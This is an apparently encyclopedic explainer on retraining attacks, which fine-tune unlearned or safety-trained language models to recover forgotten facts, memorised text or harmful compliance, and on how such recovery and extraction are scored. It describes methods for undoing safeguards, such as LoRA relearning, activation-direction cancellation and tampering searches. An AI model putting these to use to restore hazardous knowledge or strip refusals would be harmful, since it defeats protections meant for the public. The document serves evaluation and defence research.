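# Retraining attacks: testing what a language model has forgotten by training it again

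## What is a retraining attack?

A retraining attack tests whether a language model has forgotten something. The tester takes a model that seems to have lost some knowledge, skill or memorised text, trains it a little further, and measures how much comes back. Researchers mostly use the test to check unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data. The test also works on safety training. If a lot comes back, and the extra training could not have taught it, the material was still in the model and the earlier treatment had only suppressed it.

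Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested a retraining attack on a model they knew still contained the facts it seemed to have forgotten. They made up names, gave each a random birth year, and trained the model on the pairs until it got 98% of them right, changing only the first half of its layers. Then they trained it to fail on these people, changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35%, while the model still got 82% right on a separate group of invented people whose birth years it was meant to keep. Finally, they trained it on some of the lost birth years and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the others rose to 83%, even though knowing one random birth year doesn't help in guessing another. A model that had never seen any of the birth years got the same final training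 and never passed 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### What the extra training changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. In pretraining, the weights start out random, and an optimiser adjusts them over an enormous body of text so that the model predicts each next fragment better. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Each step in either process changes a great many weights slightly and doesn't store facts in labelled places, so nobody can inspect the weights to look up whether the model still contains a particular birthday. Testers therefore use indirect methods, such as training the model again.

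Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adapters (LoRA) are the usual way to avoid this. The attacker freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%. An attack on a mid-sized model therefore does not need a laboratory's hardware. The attacks in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA.

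Unlearning methods are themselves a kind of fine-tuning. They work from a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, on which its performance should stay. Three of them come up again and again:

- Gradient difference trains in reverse on the forget set, pushing the model's error up, while it trains normally on the retain set.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading, on forget-set topics and holds them steady on other text.
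- NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats forget-set answers as rejected responses and lowers their probability relative to the original model, with a push that weakens as the probability drops.

Refusal training, by contrast, teaches the model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying knowledge, so a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) can sometimes still get the answer. Deeb and Roger present unlearning as the stronger safeguard because no prompt can extract knowledge that the weights do not contain. But that holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge, and the methods above could also succeed by producing something closer to a refusal that is very hard to overcome. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning easily reversed both alignment training and unlearning,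 sometimes with little data.

### The models in the comparison

The birthday experiment uses four kinds of model that appear in nearly all this work. The original model still has the material. The treated model has gone through unlearning, safety training or some other training that lowered its score. The attacked model is the treated model after the retraining attack. The clean reference is a model that never saw the target data and goes through the same attack for comparison.

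Many tests leave out the clean reference, a model that never trained on the target content. Without it, a rise from 35% to 83% could mean either that retraining recovered the content or that it simply taught it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same comparison and its ideal outcome, in which harmless fine-tuning does not bring out the target content in a model trained from scratch without it. For facts that a model learned in pretraining, a clean reference requires filtering the whole training corpus and pretraining again, which Deeb and Roger call impractical. Invented facts avoid this problem because any model that has not yet trained on them can serve as the reference. This is why tests often use made-up birthdays or TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. However, Deeb and Roger also found that some unlearning methods look better on facts added by fine-tuning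 than on facts from pretraining.

In much of the unlearning literature, "retraining" means training from scratch without the data, and the "retrained model" is the clean reference that an unlearning method tries to imitate. A reader who mistakes it for the attacked model will read the results table backwards. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses the word both ways in a single table caption, for the network trained from scratch and for the time needed "to retrain on the forgotten samples". Other authors call the clean reference the "gold" model. The attack is also called "relearning", the term Hu and colleagues use.

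### What defines an attack

The outcome of a retraining attack depends on what the attacker trained on, how hard the attacker tried, and how the tester measured recovery. A report that an attack recovered nothing is incomplete without these details.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of fine-tuning data: samples from the forget set, samples from a closely related domain, and unrelated samples. Training on the test questions can reteach the answers, so Hu and colleagues require training text that is not enough to answer them. They want to test "relearning" and not simply "learning". Their attacker gets either a skewed subset of the forget set or loosely related public text. This restriction makes the attack less powerful. In the TOFU experiments of *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples recovered far less than the examples themselves,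 and the strongest attack mixed forgotten examples with retained ones.

The attack budget covers the number of examples and training steps, the computation, and the search over settings. Published budgets vary widely. *BLADE* (2026) uses one pass over the forget set at one learning rate with one random seed. Deeb and Roger run six passes at each of six learning rates, check the score after every pass and keep the best. The difference matters because a badly tuned attack can fail in the same way as an attack on a robust model. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, switching the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) to plain stochastic gradient descent eliminated recovery in every model in the comparison, including the clean reference. Another optimiser, Adafactor, severely damaged the general performance of all of them. Neither result can be used to judge how well the models had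 forgotten. With enough passes, however, the knowledge returned under every unlearning method, and the methods differed only in how quickly it did.

Some researchers score a retraining attack as accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before, some as a ratio to the original model's accuracy, and some as the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed level. All of these scores require a model that still works after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Some recovered very little and looked resistant because the unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour.

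### What comes back

The kind of thing the model has lost also matters. A model that knows a fact, such as when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, can complete a sentence about it or choose the right option, so Deeb and Roger unlearn facts as plain text and test them as multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues give an example from TOFU. Asked to name another famous book by an invented author, the original model answered "Le Petit Sultan", and the model after unlearning answered "Tensor Law". After fine-tuning on questions and answers that mentioned only a different book by the same author, the model answered "Le Petit Sultan" again. Because the title is invented, general knowledge is an unlikely source for it.

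Memorisation is a narrower matter, because it requires the model to reproduce a particular sequence of words, not just know what a passage is about. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model until it had memorised passages of a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn them. After they trained it again on general descriptions of the main characters, which GPT-4 had written and which contained no text from the novels, the model again reproduced passages verbatim.

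Retraining attacks are harder to interpret when they test for capabilities rather than facts. A capability lets a model solve problems it has not seen before, and it can't be split into independent pieces the way a list of birthdays can. Training a model on half of a set of coding problems teaches it, to some extent, to code, so success on the other half doesn't show that it had the skill before. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method does not cover capabilities for this reason, and they removed skill-based questions from WMDP before using it. Evidence that a model still has a capability must come from how little training the model needs to perform well, and from how the same training affects a model that never had the skill.

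### A threat and a diagnosis

People run these attacks for two purposes, which call for different designs.

One purpose of a retraining attack is to find out what an adversary could do. Hu and colleagues describe an adversary who has neither the original model nor the complete forget set. If the developer has published the weights, the adversary can fine-tune them with enough computing power. If not, the adversary may be able to upload a dataset to a fine-tuning service sold by the developer or a hosting company. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes a similar adversary, an apparently normal user who obtains auxiliary data and fine-tunes the deployed model to restore what the operator erased. For this purpose, the main question is whether making the treated model useful to the attacker takes less effort than doing the same with a model that never had the knowledge. If it doesn't, the attacker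 gains nothing from any knowledge that remains. Whether the attack uncovered old knowledge or taught it again makes little difference to the victim, as long as the attacker ends up with a useful model.

The other purpose is to learn whether unlearning removed information from the weights or only kept it out of the model's answers. Deeb and Roger make the idea of removal precise with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the founding date. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from those produced in our world. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the founding date is zero. Nobody can compute that quantity for a real language model,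 so retraining serves as a rough substitute.

When a retraining attack is used for diagnosis, it helps to give the attacker generous access. *Beyond Forgetting* gives its attacker full access to the weights of both the original model and the treated one. A real attacker who had the original would have no reason to attack the treated model, but this access is reasonable in a test of what the treated model has forgotten. However, the attacker must not have data that gives the answers away, because retraining could then teach the model the knowledge being tested for. Other probes avoid this risk because they leave the weights alone and change only the prompt or the activations while the model runs, but retraining can uncover knowledge that a prompt cannot.

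### Savings, old associations and relearning time

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to measure how much remains of something a person can no longer recite. With himself as the only subject, he learned series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could say them twice without a mistake, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again to the same standard. He measured what had persisted as the share of the original learning time he saved when relearning. He saved about half after an hour, a third after a day, and a fifth after a month. He also explained that the work of relearning is meaningful only when compared with a clean reference, the work needed when no traces exist.

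In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small neural network 100 random pairs of input and output patterns, then 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its memory of the other 50 improved too, at first almost as much. Retraining on only 10 had the same effect on the remaining 90. Since the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred one from another. Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each association is spread over many connections, so retraining on some of them pushes all the weights back towards their old values. For a simplified network with no hidden layer, they calculated that when half the pairs are retrained, the others at first improve about 94% as much. The benefit shrinks as retraining goes on. They credit Hinton and Sejnowski with first describing the effect,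 in 1986. The birthday experiment has the same design, but replaces the five new pairs with a treatment meant to cause forgetting.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* introduced relearning as a test of deliberate forgetting. Golatkar and colleagues worked with image classifiers and defined re-learn time as the number of passes over the forgotten images that a treated network needs before its error on them falls to a fixed threshold. They argued that if a network relearns quickly, its weights probably still contain information about the images, even if its answers have changed. In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), the same three researchers described how an attacker can fine-tune a network on a set of samples and use the time it takes to work out whether the network's owner had trained it on them. They also did not count a change in output alone as forgetting, because the model "still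 contains information, it is just not visible outside".

Their networks were small enough to train again from scratch without the forgotten images, so every re-learn time had a baseline from a network that had never seen those images. Deeb and Roger object that relearning times for language models usually lack such a baseline. If a model's score recovers after some number of steps, that number alone is not enough to tell whether the model remembered the material or learned it anew.

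## How are recovery and extraction scored?

Scores for recovered facts use up to four accuracies, all measured on the same test questions. B and A are the treated model's accuracies before and after the attack. O and C are the accuracies of the original model and the clean reference after the same attack. In an invented example, B is 35%, A is 62%, O is 70% and C is 31%. The table shows five scores calculated from these numbers, then the same scores for a treated model that retains none of the facts. That model starts at 25% by guessing among four options and ends at 31%, like the clean reference.

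| Score | Formula | Invented example | Model holding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | A | 62% | 31% |
| Gain over the treated model | A − B | 27 points | 6 points |
| Recovery rate | A / O | 62/70 = 89% | 31/70 = 44% |
| Share of the lost gap regained | (A − B) / (O − B) | 27/35 = 77% | 6/45 = 13% |
| Corrected for the clean reference | (A − C) / (O − C) | 31/39 = 79% | 0% |

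Accuracy after the attack matters most when the worry is misuse, because it measures the model an attacker ends up with. Deeb and Roger also use it as a rough gauge of what information remains in the weights, and treat a score close to chance as a sign that the information is probably gone.

The gain measures how much the attack changed the model's accuracy, and it depends heavily on the accuracy before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both the gain and the accuracy after the attack, and the two can rank methods in opposite orders. On cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%, one treated model rose from 20.2% to 37.2% and another from 31.7% to 43.3%. The second model gained less, 11.6 points against 17.0, but finished with the higher score. Part of the larger gain may not be recovered knowledge,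 because guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so nearly 5 of the 17 points only bring the model back to chance.

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as A divided by O. The original model has to go through the attack too, because the attack can improve scores for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Their attack trains the model on multiple-choice questions, so it can get better at the format as well as the facts. A recovery rate of 89% means that after identical training the treated model does 89% as well as the original. It doesn't mean that 89% of the knowledge survived, since a model that retained none of the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 44%.

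This floor changes how to read low recovery rates. On facts about invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger got recovery rates below 35% for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Their clean reference answered 31.2% of the same kind of questions correctly. If the original model answered about 98% correctly, as the model in their layer-freezing experiment did, a model that retained none of the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 32%. A rate just under 35% would then mean that the attack recovered almost none of the facts, rather than a third of them.

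The share of the lost gap regained is the fraction of the treatment's effect that the attack undid. It changes with B even when the attacked model stays the same. If the treatment in the example had lowered accuracy to 20% instead of 35%, and the attack still raised it to 62%, the share would be 84% instead of 77%. Some researchers also calculate the gap from the original model's score before the attack. If that score were 64%, the same 27-point gain would count as 27/29, or 93%.

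Subtracting the clean reference from both A and O removes the effects of guessing and of anything the model learns from the attack itself. Of the five scores, this one comes closest to measuring the share of the knowledge that the treatment left in place. But it needs a clean reference, which many tests lack. Testers often limit how much the treatment may lower performance on general benchmarks, so that all five scores stay meaningful.

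### Why the clean reference needs the same attack

A retraining attack can improve a model's answers about target data it never had, either by teaching the question format or by training on data that contains clues to the answers. Ideally, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, such a model recovers nothing. That is a reasonable expectation for invented authors, because ordinary text has no clues to their lives, but a poor one for facts that can be predicted from each other.

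Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, measured the problem in knowledge graphs, which store facts as an entity, a relation and another entity, such as a person, "born in" and a city. The models are far simpler than language models. Each entity and relation has its own row of numbers, and a formula combines three rows into a score for how plausible a fact is. Fazel and colleagues used a graph of 14,541 entities from Freebase, a public database, and applied several unlearning methods to remove 10% of its training facts. They also trained a clean reference from scratch without those facts. Then they gave every model, including the clean reference, the same further training on true facts, none of them from the forget set. This training imitated the routine updating of a graph as new facts arrive, rather than an attack in the usual sense.

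The study scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each forgotten fact, the tester hides one of the two entities, has the model rank the candidates, and divides 1 by the position of the right one. First place earns 1, tenth place earns 0.1, and the score is the average. With TransE, the main model type, the original model scored 0.273 on the forgotten facts. The clean reference scored 0.221 without having seen any of them, because a model can infer many of them from the rest of the graph. For instance, if the graph still includes someone's birthplace and the country that city is in, a model can often guess a deleted nationality.

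GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method, lowered the score to 0.230, so a tester who checked straight after unlearning would have seen little difference between the treated model and the clean reference. During further training, the treated model's score rose by 0.079 and the clean reference's by 0.035. Fazel and colleagues count only the difference, 0.044, as a failure to forget. A tester who scored the clean reference only before further training would have counted the full 0.079, overstating the failure by about 80%.

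The difference is easier to interpret as a share of what unlearning was supposed to erase. Fazel and colleagues divide it by the gap between the original model and the clean reference before further training, which gives 76% for GraphDPO. They also report an alternative that divides each model's rise by its own shortfall from the original model, then subtracts. For their own unlearning method on TransH, another type of model, the same training runs give 72% with the shared denominator and 7% with separate ones. Separate denominators can make recovery look small because a treatment that pushes the forgotten facts further down creates a larger shortfall to divide by. Fazel and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the raw difference and the shared-denominator version.

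The baseline also has some error, because it depends on the random seed. When the clean reference was trained twice more with different seeds, its rise under the settings used for GraphDPO varied from 0.034 to 0.042. GraphDPO's excess therefore ranged from 0.037 to 0.045, depending on which reference was subtracted. Repeating the baseline takes little time for models this small. Training from scratch took four minutes even on a larger graph with 77,951 entities.

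Because large language models don't allow a comparison with a clean reference, some researchers have looked for tests that don't need one. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) splits the supposedly forgotten data into two halves and tests whether the model's internal representations of them are statistically dependent, as they would be if training on the data had left a trace. This could show that some influence remains, but it doesn't estimate how many answers an attacker could recover.

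### Guessing and sampling error

A model that knows nothing does not always score exactly 25% on four-option questions. Deeb and Roger's clean reference got as high as 31.2%, probably in part because they reported the highest accuracy they could get. Their usual search over settings takes the best of dozens of noisy measurements, so luck in any one of them can raise the final figure. The search affects the treated model and the original in the same way, so a clean reference that went through a shorter search would set the floor too low. Fazel and colleagues limit this effect by using half of their test facts to choose each method's worst case from 48 training setups and reporting the score on the other half.

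Small test sets add uncertainty. Deeb and Roger test on 157 questions at a time and run the attack twice, with different questions held out. They put the sampling error at at most 1.96 × √(1 / (4 × 2 × 157)), or about 5.5 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence.

The error grows when one score is divided by another. If each accuracy in the invented example came from 314 questions, with independent errors, the recovery rate would be 89%, give or take about 10 points. The corrected score would be 79%, give or take about 17 points. Its error is larger because subtracting the clean reference shrinks the denominator from 70 points to 39. The corrected score best isolates remaining knowledge, but it is also the noisiest, so a difference of 5 or 10 points between two unlearning methods on a test this size may be due to chance.

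### When a correct option is not a recovered answer

Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. In a forced-choice test, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable option as its answer. An attack can make the correct option the most probable without enabling the model to state or explain the fact.

One researcher looked into this by reading what unlearned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote after an intervention had raised their scores. In the main intervention, which involved no retraining, the researcher found the average direction in which the original and unlearned models' activations differed on forget-set prompts, and cancelled that direction while the unlearned model ran. On the biology questions in WMDP, this raised the score of a model treated with RMU from 28.0% to 53.9%, and that of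 a model treated with a variant of RMU from 34.3% to 57.9%. The original model scored 73.2%, so by the usual calculation the intervention recovered 57% and 61% of the points lost in unlearning.

The researcher then had both models write out answers to questions where their choice had changed. Only 40% of the first model's answers and 47% of the second's gave reasoning that supported the correct option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice or was incoherent, or the model picked the correct option without supporting it.

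These percentages should also be compared with a baseline. On questions the two models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. Most of the bad reasoning therefore came from damage the models already had, and the intervention accounts for a gap of 23 points in one model and 13 in the other. The samples were small. An even smaller check after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems found a similar pattern, but the person judging the answers knew which group each one belonged to.

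A model treated with NPO regained 64% of the lost gap, more than either RMU model, but wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. A rise in forced-choice accuracy can still be evidence that some trace of the right answers is in the weights, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could get usable answers out of the model.

The format of the unlearning data can instead make a model look more forgetful than it is. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference worked best when unlearning, attack and test all used multiple-choice questions and the unlearning loss covered only the answers. They also cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions brought back information from an unlearned model. If a test uses only the format used in unlearning, a model may pass because it fails at that kind of question, even though the facts remain available in another form. Deeb and Roger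 guard against this by switching from plain text to multiple-choice questions.

### How memorised text is scored

For memorised text, the tester splits a sequence from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, then gives the model the prefix. The sequence counts as extracted if the model continues with the suffix. The extraction rate is the number of extracted sequences divided by the number tested. In a retraining attack, the tester compares the rates before and after the extra training.

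The most common extraction test is greedy extraction, in which the model outputs its single most probable token (a word or word fragment) at every step. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can miss memorised text. Prompted with 50 tokens from a training example, Pythia 12B, a model with public training data, matched the next 36 tokens under greedy extraction. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so the output diverged and never matched again. If the model had produced that token, every later token in the true suffix would have been its first choice. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix.

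Probabilistic extraction uses that chance as the score. The tester multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the suffix, each given the correct text before it. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling. If the product is q, the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 16.2%, that chance is just over 50% for four attempts and over 90% for 14. Hayes and colleagues call a sequence (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts produce it with probability p or more. They don't recommend values for n and p, because a leak that is tolerable for a generic phrase may not be tolerable for personal information.

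*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a sequence as extracted if q is at least 0.001, or about once in 1,000 attempts. An extraction rate at that threshold can't be compared directly with a greedy rate, even for the same model and text.

Exact matching also rejects a passage that differs from the original by a single token. Near-verbatim extraction allows a fixed number of token insertions, deletions or replacements, and adds up the probabilities of all continuations within that limit. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. Adding two slightly different continuations, one of them the greedy output, brought the total to at least 35.8%.

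Calculating the full total is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences are within two replacements of a 50-token suffix. Cooper and colleagues therefore search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that qualify. The true risk is at least as high as this sum. On Wikipedia text, the share of sequences they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, another open model, rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with near-verbatim matching.

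### Why the usual minimum is 50 tokens

If the suffix is too short, a model can produce it without having memorised anything, just as almost any language model will continue "the United States of" with "America". *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) requires a match of at least 50 consecutive tokens (somewhat under 40 words of English), a length chosen by experiment to rule out accidental overlaps. Many other studies also use 50 tokens for the suffix, and often for the prefix too, though Hayes and colleagues cite one that uses 32 for both.

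The minimum excludes short leaks such as a person's name, which can do harm even if the model recites nothing else. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) therefore tests four-token names after 50-token prefixes, as well as the usual 50-token suffixes.

Shorter matches need a negative control, which means running the same measurement on text that the model could not have memorised. Anything that counts as extracted there is a false positive. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a measure of book coverage for accepting five-word matches without this control. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows how to include one by testing every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens on OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 training sequences and 5,000 matched controls. Probabilistic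 extraction produces a continuous score, so at each length the tester can raise the threshold until only a chosen share of the controls pass. Greedy extraction gives only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust. After a retraining attack, the tester should run the controls on the attacked model, because fine-tuning on similar text could make chance matches more common.

It is difficult to find text that was certainly not in a model's training data, since new books quote old ones. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses books published after the models' training as controls. For one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice counted as extracted. When Microsoft's Phi 4 was tested on a different book, four short passages counted as extracted, but they were famous quotations that were probably in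 its training data from other sources.

A few contaminated controls can distort a strict test. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 12 of the 5,000 controls turned out to be contaminated. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows only five controls to pass, so those 12 can determine the threshold if they score highly. Leaving them in then sets the threshold too high, and the test underestimates memorisation.

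## Why must the model keep its benchmark scores?

A model can do badly on material it was meant to forget because it has lost that material, or because the treatment damaged its performance on everything. To tell these apart, testers also run a general benchmark, a test on subjects that the treatment should not affect. A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to virology. Benchmark retention is the treated model's score on the general benchmark divided by the original model's score. If the original scored 60% and the treated model scores 57%, benchmark retention is 95%.

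Evaluators need to check the model's benchmark scores both after the unlearning treatment and after the retraining attack. If the scores are far below the original model's after the treatment, a failed attack may show only that the model is broken. If they are far below after the attack, the attacker may have recovered the material in a model too damaged to be of much use.

### When the treatment breaks the model

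*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1, which show how a broken model can appear robust. Each attack used LoRA to train the model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for four of the versions. The general score covers MMLU except for the subjects closest to the forget set.

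| Unlearning method | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, not attacked) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent (reverse training on the forget set) | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
| ATU (align-then-unlearn) | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |

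Averaged over the two WMDP subjects, the RMU model gained 27 points and the Adaptive-RMU model gained 30, which brought both within a point of the original model's 57%. The gradient ascent model gained nothing, but it also scored 26.8% on general questions, barely above chance, and its benchmark retention was 41%. When a model guesses at everything, its scores can't show whether it still contains particular facts. A tester who looked only at the gain would still call this model by far the most robust of the three. Two other collapsed models in the study gained at most 1.2 points.

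ATU's gain was also close to zero, but because it had hardly changed the model, so there was nothing to recover. The gain alone doesn't distinguish a nearly unchanged model from a collapsed one or from successful removal. The tester also needs the target score before the attack, to confirm that the model lost something, and the general score, to confirm that it kept most of its other abilities.

Collapse doesn't always protect a model from the attack. When the study applied gradient ascent to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's general score fell from 60.4% to 26.3%. The same attack then raised it to 54.5% and increased the average WMDP score by 16.5 points. The study interprets this as repair of a collapsed model rather than recovery of the targeted knowledge. But retraining on 50 documents from the forget set could not have taught the model so many unrelated subjects. Its general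 knowledge must have survived the collapse, and some of the targeted knowledge probably did too. So if a collapsed model recovers nothing, that is not good evidence of removal, because the attack may have failed to repair the model.

Before attacking a model, testers limit how far the treatment may reduce its general ability, which avoids much of this confusion. Deeb and Roger, for example, use a 5% limit.

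### The attack as a constrained search

The same kind of limit can apply to the attack. An attacker can often raise the target score by training harder, but this also tends to damage the model's other abilities. The highest target score from any attack may therefore come from a model that nobody would want to use.

The alternative is to search for the best attack that leaves the model in working order. Let T(a) be the target score after attack a, G(a) the general score after the same attack, and G₀ the original model's general score. The tester chooses a cap e, the largest relative loss of general ability that still counts as acceptable, and looks for:

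the highest T(a) among attacks within the budget, subject to G(a) ≥ (1 − e) × G₀

In an invented example, the original model has a general score of 60, and the tester tries three attacks on the treated model.

| Attack | Target score | General score | Benchmark retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 45 | 58 | 97% |
| Medium | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| Heavy | 63 | 41 | 68% |

Under a 5% cap, the general score must be at least 57. Only the light attack qualifies, so the reported result is 45. Under a 10% cap, the minimum falls to 54, the medium attack also qualifies, and the result is 60. With no cap, the result is 63. All three results come from the same treated model and the same attacks, so a reported score is hard to interpret without the cap.

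A tester who wants a recovery rate should use the same cap in the search on the original model. Otherwise the two scores in the ratio come from attackers under different restrictions.

Whether to limit how far the attack can lower benchmark scores depends on the purpose of the test. A limit makes sense when testing for misuse, because an attacker usually wants a working model. When testing whether the facts are still in the weights, a limit on the attack can hide evidence. Suppose only the heavy attack brings back a set of invented birthdays. The attacked model may be useless for anything else, but it couldn't have learned random birth years from being damaged, so a high score on them still shows that the treatment left them in place. Both tests need a limit on how far the treatment lowers benchmark scores.

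### A benchmark with a 10% cap

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a capped search to test whether models keep refusing harmful requests after someone tampers with them. The search targets this behaviour rather than forgotten knowledge. Responses are scored with StrongREJECT, which rates each one from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The general benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

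The benchmark's main comparison covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, most of which involve fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings. The benchmark reports the combination with the highest harmfulness score among those that lower the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% relative to the original model. For every model, at least one attack met this condition and reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

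The cap changed some results considerably. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller models. Without a cap, the search sometimes selected badly damaged models. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by full fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but had lost most of the ability needed to give useful answers.

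Hossain and colleagues give this as their main reason for the cap, though they concede that an attack may not always need to preserve general ability to succeed. They see the cap partly as a safeguard against a search that raises the harmfulness score without making the model more dangerous. That problem is less serious for multiple-choice tests of facts, because a broken model tends to guess, which lowers its score.

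Measuring the drop from the model before tampering can also hide damage done by a defence, because the baseline then seems to be the defended model, which may already have lost a lot of capability. TAR, which trains a model to withstand later tampering, lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also cut MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any attack. A 10% cap on the drop from the defended model allows a final score as low as about 16%. Measured from the original model, the same cap would require about 41%, well above the defended model's 18%.

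Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced MMLU-Pro scores on two versions of Llama 3 from 38–46% to 7–9%. Their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Measuring retention from the original model would have shown the damage in a single number. When retention is measured from the defended model instead, readers have to check that model's general score separately.

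### Models that collapse on purpose

Some defences cause collapse deliberately. The developer trains a model that works normally but loses its general ability if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The attacker then can't get a model that both works and complies with harmful requests. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) credits the general idea to a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues and proposes a method called SEAM.

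SEAM relies on gradients, which describe how the model's error changes as its weights change. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful examples, where a low error means the model readily produces the harmful answers, and let g_b be the gradient of the error on harmless examples. A small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful examples moves the weights by −η g_h, which changes the error on harmless examples by about −η (g_h · g_b). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so the error on harmless examples rises and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

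SEAM gives the model this property by penalising similarity between the two gradients. It also raises the error on harmful examples in advance, so an attacker needs more steps, which do more damage. A third part of the training teaches refusals and keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on gradient similarity, attacks no longer had much effect on general ability. When they removed the refusal training, the model scored close to chance even before an attack.

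*CTRAP* (2025) proposes a similar defence, which gradually degrades a model's basic language ability when someone trains it to be harmful. Wang and colleagues describe simulating one step of harmful fine-tuning and training the model so that it tends to output a fixed token after that step.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its average score on four general benchmarks exceeds 30%. The original Llama 2 model averaged 51.6%, so an attacked model can lose up to 42% of its general score and still count as useful. This cap is much looser than *TamperBench*'s, so more attacks count as successful. Even so, none of the attacks in their main tests compromised SEAM.

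A further experiment used some categories of harmful content to build the defence and others to attack it. Before the attack, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 5.0 and a general score of 51.6, while SEAM had scores of 3.8 and 50.9.

| Learning rate (multiple of the lowest) | Undefended model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
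| 5 | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

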